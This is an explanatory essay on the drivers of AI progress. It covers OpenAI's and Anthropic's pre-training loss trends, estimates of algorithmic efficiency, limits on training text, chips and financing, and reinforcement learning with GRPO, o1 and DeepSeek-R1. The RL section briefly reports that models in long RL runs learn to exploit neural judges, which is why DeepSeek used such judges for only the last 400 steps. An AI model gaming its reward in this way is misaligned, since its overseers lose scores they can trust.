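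凤凰网 reports that METR also noted that the capability index had not sped up by anywhere near the same factor. This is unsurprising, because points on the index and nats of loss are different units, and the earlier gains on the index came largely from reinforcement learning while the loss was flat. If those gains had slowed just as pre-training improved, the index would have kept rising at a steady rate.

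### Why the loss might have fallen faster

The simplest explanation for the break is that OpenAI had a backlog. gw argues that the company solved the problems that had held up its pre-training, applied two years of ordinary research at once, and then used computing power it had previously been unable to use well. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the pre-training behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that the very largest runs take three to four months, so there was time for one or more further increases in scale. gw does not claim certainty, but calls this the hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

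On this account, the fast decline should end once OpenAI has used up the research backlog and the spare compute. The timing of the losses fits the spare compute explanation better than the backlog one. If GPT-5.5 had only about the same loss as GPT-4.5, then the research that was ready by the spring let OpenAI match its earlier best loss at a lower cost, and the later, presumably larger runs produced most of the further decline.

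Another explanation is that AI systems have begun to speed up the research that improves pre-training, in which case the fast decline could continue or become faster still. Many people have interpreted the recent acceleration in abilities this way. nostalgebraist doubts it in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), an ongoing LessWrong thread. The capability trend for OpenAI's models became about twice as steep in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. The slope for Anthropic's models roughly doubled only in late 2025. If each company sped up once, at a different time, Anthropic may just have gone through the same change later than OpenAI.

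That argument concerns the capability index, but one can ask the same question about loss. If AI assistance were the main cause, the losses of other leading companies ought to have turned downwards at about the same time. Anthropic's figures, which Kaplan published in reply to Pachocki, allow a partial check. These are the values that 凤凰网 gives:

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss, in Anthropic's units |
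|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The two companies use different test data and different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. 凤凰网 describes Anthropic's curve as turning sharply down in 2026, but the turn looks milder when expressed as annual rates. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview and by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the November internal model. The later rate is about twice the earlier one, compared with seven times for OpenAI. Even this twofold difference overstates the 2026 improvement, because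 the 2026 period starts with a released model and ends with an unreleased one.

Anthropic's curve therefore makes the backlog the more likely main explanation for OpenAI's sharp break, perhaps with some general acceleration as well. The evidence is thin, because part of Anthropic's decline comes from charting the mid-sized Sonnet models alongside the larger Opus, Fable and Mythos, and there are no values between February 2025 and April 2026.

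Better data could distinguish between the explanations. If OpenAI published the compute used for each run, outsiders could see how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs. OpenAI could also train two small models on equal compute, one with 2023 methods and one with 2026 methods, to isolate the effect of research. A dated list of the improvements would show whether they accumulated over two years or arrived quickly after coding agents became useful. The next few models will also help, because only the backlog theory predicts that progress will soon slow again.

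### Doubts about the measurement

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart is partly an artifact of the measurement. thezvi, who reports this, thinks this is possible but unlikely.

A change of tokenizer complicates the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a list of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o introduced one of about 200,000. A longer list usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token even if a model predicts the text equally well. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. If it did not, and if the new tokenizer splits the test code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.859 on GPT-4's tokens, and the apparent flat stretch would be a fall of about 0.05 nats.

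Such a correction would make the years before 2026 look better and the break less sharp. It could not remove the fall from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again between the two models, this time to one that splits code into smaller pieces. Reporting the loss per character would resolve the question.

The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. With 100,000 independent tokens and a standard deviation of about 2 nats per token, the average loss would have a standard error of about 0.006 nats. Tokens in the same file are not independent, which makes the true error larger, but much of the error cancels when comparing two models because they are tested on the same tokens. Differences as small as the 0.002 nats between GPT-4o and o3 are not meaningful. A fall of 0.14 nats is too large to be a sampling accident unless the set is tiny.

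The objection that seems most serious to me concerns what the test set contains.

The test consists entirely of code from OpenAI. Developers have put great effort into coding since 2024, and Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as a typical subject of pre-training research. A model that sees more code in training will predict code better, whether or not it improves at anything else. Earlier experiments found that loss on code is a poor guide to common sense. Files in OpenAI's codebase also resemble one another, so a model trained on more of the company's other code would have a lower loss on the test files, even if it had never seen them.

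Defenders of the chart can reply that better prediction of code is a real and valuable ability, and that the recent models have also improved in mathematics. Raschka finds it fascinating how well the loss still tracks the performance people perceive in practice. These replies show that the newer models are better, but not that the loss on other kinds of text fell at the same rate, which a claim about general ability requires. OpenAI could answer the objection by publishing losses on books, scientific papers and conversation.

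Some details of training also change the loss without changing what the finished model can do. Kaplan's examples, as summarised by 凤凰网, include how a developer reduces the learning rate at the end of a run, extra training objectives alongside next-token prediction, and a mismatch in format between the test and training data. He worries that companies subject to a limit on loss could use such choices to make their models look weaker, at almost no commercial cost. The same choices could have accidentally moved individual points on OpenAI's chart. There is no sign that they account for the whole decline, and Anthropic's separately measured loss also fell in 2026.

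### Loss by date and loss by compute

OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates instead of compute, so it does not test a scaling law even if every value on it is accurate. The flat stretch might mean that larger runs had stopped lowering loss, or that OpenAI was not doing any. The fall in 2026 might come from more compute, better methods, better data or a mixture of them.

One can try to estimate compute from the losses, but the estimate depends heavily on the irreducible loss of the test code, which is unknown. The figures below use the corrected Chinchilla exponent, under which the loss above the irreducible level is proportional to compute to the power −0.178. The middle column gives the increase in effective compute needed to go from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's. The last column gives the loss that GPT-4.5 should have reached with ten times GPT-4's compute.

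| Assumed irreducible loss | Effective compute, GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra | Predicted loss of GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 times | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | 36 times | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | about 900 times | 0.84 |

The increases in the middle column range from one that a company could achieve in a year or two to one that seems implausible. The losses alone are not enough to determine where in this range the true figure falls.

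GPT-4.5 is the only model with both a known loss and a rough compute estimate, and its loss of 0.876 is higher than any of the predictions. Kaplan's 2020 exponent, with no floor, predicts 0.81. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the largest run of its time did worse than the scaling laws predicted, so the disappointment would be due partly to step 1 as well as to price.

The gap could have other explanations. GPT-4.5 may have used less than ten times GPT-4's compute, or the loss on OpenAI's code may fall more slowly with compute than the loss on DeepMind's text did. If the new tokenizer cut the test code into 4% fewer tokens and OpenAI didn't correct for this, that alone would account for the gap in the last row, though explaining the gap in the first row would take 12% fewer tokens. The run may also have gone badly, which would fit gw's account of two years of trouble with pre-training.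 GPT-4.5 can't have been close to the lowest possible loss on this test, because OpenAI's later models have reached a loss 0.14 nats lower.

Raschka has asked for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would show how much OpenAI's models improved with larger runs, but the methods and training data changed along with the compute, so the points would still not lie on a single scaling law. To show such a law, OpenAI would have to publish the series of small runs it uses to plan each large one, along with the large run's predicted and actual loss, as it did in part for GPT-4.

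## What further pre-training depends on

Larger runs and better methods both lower the loss, but they have different limits. Step 3 of the argument from scaling assumes that training efficiency, text and compute can all keep growing. Compute depends on chips, electricity and money.

### How a better method shifts the curve

Suppose researchers train models of several sizes and plot loss against compute. They then improve the method, say by filtering the training text more carefully, and repeat the runs. If reaching any given loss now takes a quarter of the compute, the curve has moved to the left by a factor of four. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains effective compute this way. A run of 10^25 FLOP with the new method counts as 4 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute.

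With an efficiency gain of *g* and a constant *K*, the corrected Chinchilla formula gives

*L* = *E* + *K* / (*g* × *C*)^0.178.

A tenfold gain in efficiency lowers the part above *E* by 34%, exactly as a tenfold increase in compute would.

This works only if the gain is the same at every scale. Some methods also make the curve steeper, so the gain grows with compute and *g* has no single value. A test on small models then understates the gain in a large run.

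### Estimates of the pace

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) produced the estimate that most later work starts from. They collected the losses of about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard test texts, along with each model's size and training data. They fitted a scaling law in which parameters and tokens become more effective every year, each at a constant rate. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens (*N* times *D*), the two rates add. If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16.8 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

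"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 14 months. The central estimate is equivalent to efficiency improving about 2.7-fold a year. The paper also found that growth in compute had contributed even more to performance gains than better methods.

Epoch AI reports that later estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its own best guess, which includes post-training, is about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. The estimates vary so widely partly because developers rarely publish their training compute. Many also assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower once this is corrected.

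Estimates that agree may not support each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a LessWrong post, discusses three figures that all imply the compute required halves every six to eight months. One of them concerns the cost of running models rather than training them, and the post attributes most of that gain to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

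Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the work of Ho's team implies for 2012 to 2023. They removed the improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time, and most had raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from LSTMs, the improvements raised efficiency 7.9-fold at this scale. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7-fold, so efficiency gains evidently don't always multiply in full.

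The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16, according to Epoch AI. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 2023 levels of compute, the switch to transformers and the later move from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's split between model size and data explained 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. On this account, much of the seemingly steady progress in algorithms came from applying two inventions at ever larger scale. Efficiency would then improve more slowly whenever compute grew more slowly.

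The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the study extrapolates the curves to about a million times that. It also left better training data out of its total because the published estimates were very uncertain. Another group has since tested the effect of training data directly.

### Better data or better models

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published model recipe (the network's design, training algorithm and settings) and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run, so they could pair a 2019 recipe with 2025 text and vice versa.

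Loss was not a fair basis for comparing the models, because a model has an advantage on test text that resembles its training text. The comparison used OLMES instead, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At 10^19 FLOP, the improvement in data from 2019 to 2025 was equivalent to using 12.0 times the compute, and the improvement in recipes was equivalent to using 3.7 times. The two gains were largely independent, since adding an effect for the recipe and an effect for the data accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

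The gain probably came from better text rather than more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 FLOP trains a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. The 2019 collection, made up of web pages that Reddit users linked and upvoted, already had about 9 billion tokens. The 2025 collection came from much broader crawls of the web, and its makers used far more sophisticated filters. Some such filters use a program trained to predict which text will improve a model's performance, so part of the gain may come from choosing text that suits benchmarks.

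If the two gains multiply, methods improved about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is well below Epoch AI's tenfold, but Patel and Han tested only public methods, left out post-training, and used tiny models. They point out that careful filtering helps a small model a lot because it has little room to store junk, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many recipe improvements also made large runs possible by keeping training stable or saving memory, and a test at 10^19 FLOP doesn't measure that benefit.

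The finding does agree with earlier evidence. Gundlach's team also found only modest gains from changes to the transformer since 2017. Beren Millidge made the same argument from the history of the field in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he thought new network designs and training algorithms were starting to contribute more. If data has been the main source of efficiency, future gains depend on how much further developers can improve a limited supply of text. Automated researchers might speed that up, since much of the work is trying a dataset and measuring the result.

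### Magic's fifty-fold gain

On the day Patel and Han published, the startup Magic announced a much larger gain. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open base model from China, with about 50 times less compute. The run took about half as much compute as GPT-3 and cost around $500,000. A run ten times larger cost about $4 million and predicted text better than every open base model Magic tested.

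Magic made these measurements itself, on test data it had assembled. It compared bits per byte, which removes the effect of the tokenizer, and fitted a scaling law to its own runs to find how much compute would match each rival. The results varied with the test:

| Test text | Gain over DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gain over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48-fold | 47-fold |
| Recent research papers | 45-fold | 35-fold |
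| Computer science papers only | 120-fold | 69-fold |
| Mathematics papers only | 21-fold | 22-fold |
| Worked solutions to private mathematics problems | 127-fold | 15-fold |

The multipliers are large partly because the curves are flat. On private code, ten times the compute lowered the loss of Magic's models by only 4%, from 0.202 to 0.194 bits per byte. A choice of training text that lowers this loss by 4% therefore counts as a tenfold gain in efficiency. Magic wants its models to write code and do AI research, and it deliberately gave less weight to subjects such as local news, sport and facts about notable people, whereas DeepSeek was training a model for general use.

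Still, no plausible mismatch in data could fully explain a 50-fold gain on code and a 45-fold gain on research papers. Magic attributes its progress to tens of changes in network design, training algorithm, training objective and data. For comparison, it estimates that two recent models from larger companies, Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark, were 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as the older Kimi K2. If Magic's recipe works as well in much larger runs, training efficiency can still improve a lot.

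### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), the best-known estimate of the supply of text, predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. The 2024 revision moved this date to about 2028, because other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages can be as useful as books and papers, and that models can learn from the same text more than once.

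The revised estimate starts from the roughly 250 billion web pages that Google indexes. An average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes, so these pages hold roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, Villalobos and colleagues estimated a median of 510 trillion, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They assumed that between 10% and 40% of this text is good enough to train on, and that repetition can stretch it up to fivefold. The summary that accompanied the revision, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), puts the resulting effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, and probably between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion.

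Under the Chinchilla rule, the available stock of text is enough for a training run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 2,500 times the estimate for GPT-4. Developers have an estimated 80% chance of reaching this limit between 2026 and 2032. Overtraining would make them reach it sooner because it uses more text for the same compute. The stock would last until 2027 with five times the usual amount of data, and would have run out in 2025 with a hundred times.

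Mixture-of-experts models need even more data. *Slowdown After 2028*, a LessWrong post from 2025, cites measurements in which a model that activates one in 32 of its parameters needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model. The post multiplies this by the 40 tokens per parameter that Meta had found best for a large Llama 3 model, which gives 240. At that ratio, a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens, and one of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would need 1,400 trillion. The largest datasets that developers had disclosed at the time, for Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, contained 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens.

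New writing won't add text fast enough to keep up with pre-training compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while the compute spent on pre-training grows about fourfold. Developers will therefore have to reuse the text they already have.

### What a repeated token is worth

Let *U* be the number of unique tokens and *R* the number of epochs, or complete passes through them. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters and found that the value of a token fades gradually each time a model sees it again. In their formula, the repeated text is worth as much as

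*D*′ = *U* × [1 + 15 × (1 − *e*^(−(*R* − 1)/15))]

tokens of fresh text. The 15 is a fitted constant. *D*′ replaces *D* in the Chinchilla formula, which gives these values:

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh tokens | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 *U* | 1.97 *U* | 97% |
| 4 | 4.0 *U* | 3.7 *U* | 91% |
| 16 | 16 *U* | 10.5 *U* | 63% |
| 40 | 40 *U* | 14.9 *U* | 36% |
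| No limit | – | 16 *U* | – |

Training for four epochs on the same text is almost as good as training once on four times as much text. In one test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens.

The formula can't describe what happens when a model overfits. However often a model repeats its data, the predicted loss never rises, whereas in practice it eventually does. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this and left the possibility out of their law. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count every repeated token as fresh and then add a penalty, in its simplest form

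*P* × (*R* − 1) × *N* / *U*,

where *P* is a constant. The penalty grows with each extra epoch and with the number of parameters per unique token, because a large model can more easily memorise a small text.

The penalty changes the best use of a large compute budget. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the optimum under the Chinchilla law is a model with 700 million parameters trained for ten epochs, while under the law of Lovelace and colleagues it is 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. They trained both models, and the larger one reached a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 20.4 for the smaller one.

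Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens directly, by comparing each repeated run with runs on fresh text. A second pass was worth between 87% and 102% of fresh text. The number of epochs at which repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones was about

2.7 × (*D* / *N*)^0.24.

That comes to between five and six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter, and ten or eleven at 300. Overtrained models, which need the most text, can evidently also repeat it more often. But when the amount of unique text was fixed, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. The common advice that four epochs are safe is an average over situations like these.

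All these experiments used far less text than a frontier run. A comment on *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that very large collections already contain a lot of redundant content. A model may learn little more from twenty explanations of the Schrödinger equation than from ten, so a second pass through 40 trillion tokens might help less than a second pass through 40 billion. Another commenter replied that a larger collection also contains more examples of rare things, which a model still needs to train on several times. Nobody seems to have tested this at the relevant scale.

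### Fixed text and unlimited compute

Extra compute eventually stops improving a model trained with standard methods on a fixed collection of text. Kim and colleagues studied this by training models on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. Training for too many epochs raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

The remedy was mostly much stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step and so makes it harder for a model to memorise details. Developers usually set it to 0.1. The best setting for the larger models was more than 30 times higher, and with it the loss fell steadily as the models grew:

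*L* = 0.05 / *N*^1.02 + 3.43,

with *N* in billions of parameters. By this fit, a model with 300 million parameters has a loss of 3.60, one with 1.4 billion has 3.47, and no single model of any size gets below 3.43 on this much text.

Kim's team trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each already did better than the limit for a single model, apparently because each model learns different features of the text. The researchers estimated that combining larger models, ensembles and repetition could eventually match the standard method with 5.17 times less data. They then distilled an ensemble of eight into one model of the original size, which kept 83% of the improvement, so customers wouldn't have to pay to run eight models.

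Under the Chinchilla rule, model size and data grow together, so a fivefold gain in data efficiency supports 25 times the compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that postpones the data shortage by two years. But the gain has to hold at a scale more than a hundred thousand times larger than the experiments, where it is only an extrapolation.

Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, describe a law from a paper led by Baron that puts all these effects together:

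*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / (*UR*)^β + *P* × (*R* − 1)^δ × (*N* / *U*^γ)^κ − *F* / (*N*^ν *U*^ε *R*^ρ) × (1 − 1/*M*)^μ.

The terms with *A* and *B* come from the Chinchilla formula, where *UR* is the number of tokens processed. The term with *P* is a more flexible form of the overfitting penalty above. The last term is the benefit of averaging *M* models, which is zero for a single model and approaches a ceiling as *M* grows. The other letters are constants fitted to the runs.

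Baron's team also worked out how weight decay and the size of each adjustment should change with model size, the amount of text and the number of epochs. This is why their advice differs from that of Lovelace's team, who kept weight decay the same at every scale and concluded that large budgets call for fewer epochs. Stronger weight decay lets larger models train for more epochs without overfitting. Lovelace's team had also found that strong weight decay cuts the penalty by about 70%. The point at which repetition stops helping therefore depends heavily on the training method.

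For 5 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla rule gives a model with 250 billion parameters. At 10^29 FLOP, the new law gives about 7,000 times as many, or 1.75 quadrillion, spread across the members of an ensemble. Vegesna and colleagues think models this large could help close the gap with people, who learn language from roughly 200 million words and have about 100 trillion connections in their brains. The comparison is loose, since people also learn from their senses long before they read.

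The figure of 7,000 probably counts some networks more than once. Some of the ensemble's members are snapshots of one network saved at different points in a single run, so they take no extra training compute. By the 6*ND* rule, 10^29 FLOP could train 1.75 quadrillion separate parameters for only about two epochs, but the plan calls for several. Running the whole ensemble would take 10,000 times as much compute per token as GPT-3, so distillation is essential. The settings still worked at 16 times the compute used to fit them, but a run of 10^29 FLOP is far beyond that.

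With a fixed amount of text, enlarging a model can also lower the loss only so far. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, model size and data each account for about half of the reducible loss at the best ratio. A developer who has run out of text can remove the model's half by enlarging the model indefinitely, which lowers the loss about as much as using 57 times the compute with unlimited text. Villalobos and colleagues reached a similar figure of up to about 100 times. Beyond that, developers can lower the loss only by finding more text or extracting more from each token.

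### Synthetic data

Developers can also have models write training text. This clearly helps when a program can check the result, as with mathematics and code, because the checker adds information the model didn't have. Small models also benefit from learning from larger ones. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it learned from and took 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

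Neither example shows that a frontier developer can replace missing human text in general. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues wrote that synthetic data had reliably improved abilities only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. Patel and Han note that the large companies now use synthetic data widely. They call whether it can extend a collection of text without harming the model a crucial question, but they didn't test it.

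Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. They counted each second of video as 30 tokens, but it may teach a model less than 30 tokens of text would. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into ordinary text could double the effective number of tokens, even when models were tested on natural language. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects synthetic data, images and video together to provide enough data for the training runs of 2030. That seems more likely for coding than for subjects where software can't check the answers.

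### Chips and electricity

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November. This is because training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, while the computing power each dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year. If this growth in compute continued until 2030, the largest training runs would use roughly 3,000 times today's compute, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

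The fivefold trend is hard to reconcile with what companies have disclosed. Extending it from the estimate for GPT-4 gives about 8 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, but most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26. The trend relies on outside estimates, and it may fit the largest runs better than the models that customers use.

The hardware for much larger runs exists. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of its theoretical speed, it could do about 5.5 × 10^27 operations in three and a half months, about 270 times the estimate for training GPT-4. But companies also use their chips for other work, mainly experiments and serving customers.

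Those other uses are one reason why training compute can't grow fivefold a year for long. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. Developers can exceed this rate for a while by giving a larger share of their chips to a single run or by letting the run last longer. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a rival who starts later can use better chips and methods. If the trend continues, runs will reach nine months around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow only about 3.6-fold a year unless developers add chips faster.

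Construction also takes longer as projects grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the wait at almost nothing for rented chips, one or two years for a data centre, and four or five for a new chip factory. Each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year. Investors prefer to build in stages and see what each one earns rather than commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once, and longer waits slow every stage. By this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of 2030 as a simple extrapolation suggests. The delay could be shorter if companies build unusually fast, as xAI did when it built the first Colossus in 122 days.

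### Money

The financing argument is simpler. Compute has grown much faster than chips have improved because companies have spent more every year, and no company can keep multiplying its spending. *Slowdown After 2028* sets out the costs for a single training system:

| Year | Cost of the system | Training compute it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $4 billion to $5 billion | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | $22 billion to $28 billion | 4 × 10^27 |
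| 2028 | $140 billion | 5 × 10^28 |
| 2030 | $770 billion | – |

According to the post, the 2028 system is just about affordable, but the 2030 one is too expensive unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth projected for 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years.

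Commenters disputed the size of the slowdown more than whether it would happen. One suggested that chipmakers' profit margins could shrink, which would lower prices, but the post's author replied that this would happen only once and save less than three years. Another expected more chip factories as well as better chips, and estimated later growth at about 1.56-fold a year, which would shorten the 22 years to 17. A later post, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, projects that training compute will grow fairly quickly until some time between 2029 and 2031, by which point a system would draw 5 gigawatts and cost at least $50 billion a year.

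Lenders were hesitating by late 2026. In October, *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) reported that they were growing noticeably more fearful and exasperated. Companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI debt in June but only $23 billion in September, according to *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026). In November, *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026) described a new worry that there might not be enough capital in existence to fund everyone's plans. A bad quarter is weak evidence of a lasting limit, because debt markets can recover within months, but it does show that investors can interrupt the trend well before 2028.

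The leading developers were still expanding their compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* quotes testimony from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. It also reports that OpenAI expected its data centres to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 10 in 2027. Whether OpenAI can continue expanding depends on revenue from its customers. *AI in 2030* calculates that AI companies' revenue will pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 if it keeps tripling every year, which would be enough to justify training runs on that scale. Step 3 of the argument from scaling depends partly on step 2, because investors will pay for the next increase in compute only if the last one produced abilities that people wanted to buy.

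Pre-training would keep improving even if financing slowed. Suppose efficiency triples every year. If compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold, and by the corrected Chinchilla exponent the reducible loss falls by 38% a year. If compute grows only 1.4-fold, effective compute grows 4.2-fold and the reducible loss still falls by 23%, as long as training text doesn't run out. But if Gundlach's team is right that the largest efficiency gains come from applying methods at greater scale, efficiency would not keep tripling once compute growth slowed.

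## Reinforcement learning and how its gains grow with compute

A shortage of human text limits reinforcement learning (RL) much less than it limits pre-training, because the model produces its own training text by attempting problems. But each problem takes many long attempts, and the model learns very little from each one. Researchers began publishing systematic measurements of how RL's gains in language models grow with compute only in 2025.

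### One training step

Suppose that a model has to find the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 13. The answer is 9. A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), turns this problem into a training step:

1. The model writes 16 solutions. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the solutions differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with 9 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It doesn't look at the reasoning.
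3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
4. Training adjusts the parameters so that the tokens of the right solutions become more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these scores.

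Scoring each solution relative to its group adjusts for the problem's difficulty. If 15 of the 16 solutions are right, each scores +0.26, while the wrong one scores −3.87. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A problem is therefore useful only while the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails, so the starting model must be good enough to succeed occasionally.

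Every token in a solution gets the same score, including those in a mistake the model later corrected. This evens out over many attempts, because useful steps turn up more often in right solutions than in wrong ones. To stop one lucky group from changing the model too much, the training method limits how far a single training update can shift the probability of a solution and penalises the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself.

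The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 models this way, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. In each training step, the first of these models, R1-Zero, wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 problems, or 512 in total. Over 10,400 steps, it wrote about 5.3 million solutions.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

Four months before R1, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 and showed that RL on reasoning could work on a large scale. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. OpenAI also recruited experts with PhDs to answer a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1 beat them. People preferred the answers of an early version of o1 to GPT-4o's in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not in some ordinary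 language tasks.

OpenAI didn't name the algorithm it used, but it published two charts in which o1's AIME score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of RL compute and with the logarithm of the compute used to think about each problem.

DeepSeek published far more detail. It started R1-Zero directly from a base model, without first showing it human-written examples of reasoning, because it thought such examples might keep the model from finding better methods. A program rewarded correct solutions, checking the final answer for mathematics and running code against a set of tests. A second reward, with equal weight, went to solutions that kept the reasoning separate from the answer. DeepSeek did not use another neural network to judge the reasoning, because models in long RL runs learn to exploit such judges.

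Over the run, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the model mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, wrote text that was hard to read and did poorly at general writing. For R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, two rounds of RL and more fine-tuning on reasoning and ordinary tasks. The AIME score rose only to 79.8%, but the AlpacaEval score, which measures how well a model answers people's requests, rose from 25% to 88%. Both models scored about 30% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge.

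For the second round of RL, DeepSeek had to use neural judges, since no program can check whether an essay is good. It used them for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training led the model to exploit them. Guo and colleagues consider RL on tasks without a reliable checker an open problem. This is a serious limit for a route to general intelligence, because much intellectual work has no such checker.

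### Why the reasoning grew longer

R1-Zero's solutions grew steadily longer during training, even though its reward did not depend on length. This probably happened because longer solutions were more often right. A model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so it can do more computation on a hard problem only by writing more tokens. It can also use the extra tokens to find its own mistakes.

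If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it solves the whole problem 35% of the time. If it also rereads its work, finds half of its errors and redoes those steps with the same 90% accuracy, it gets each step right 94.5% of the time and the whole problem 57% of the time. Solutions that happen to include checking therefore score above the group average more often, so training makes checking more common until, after thousands of training steps, the model does it routinely.

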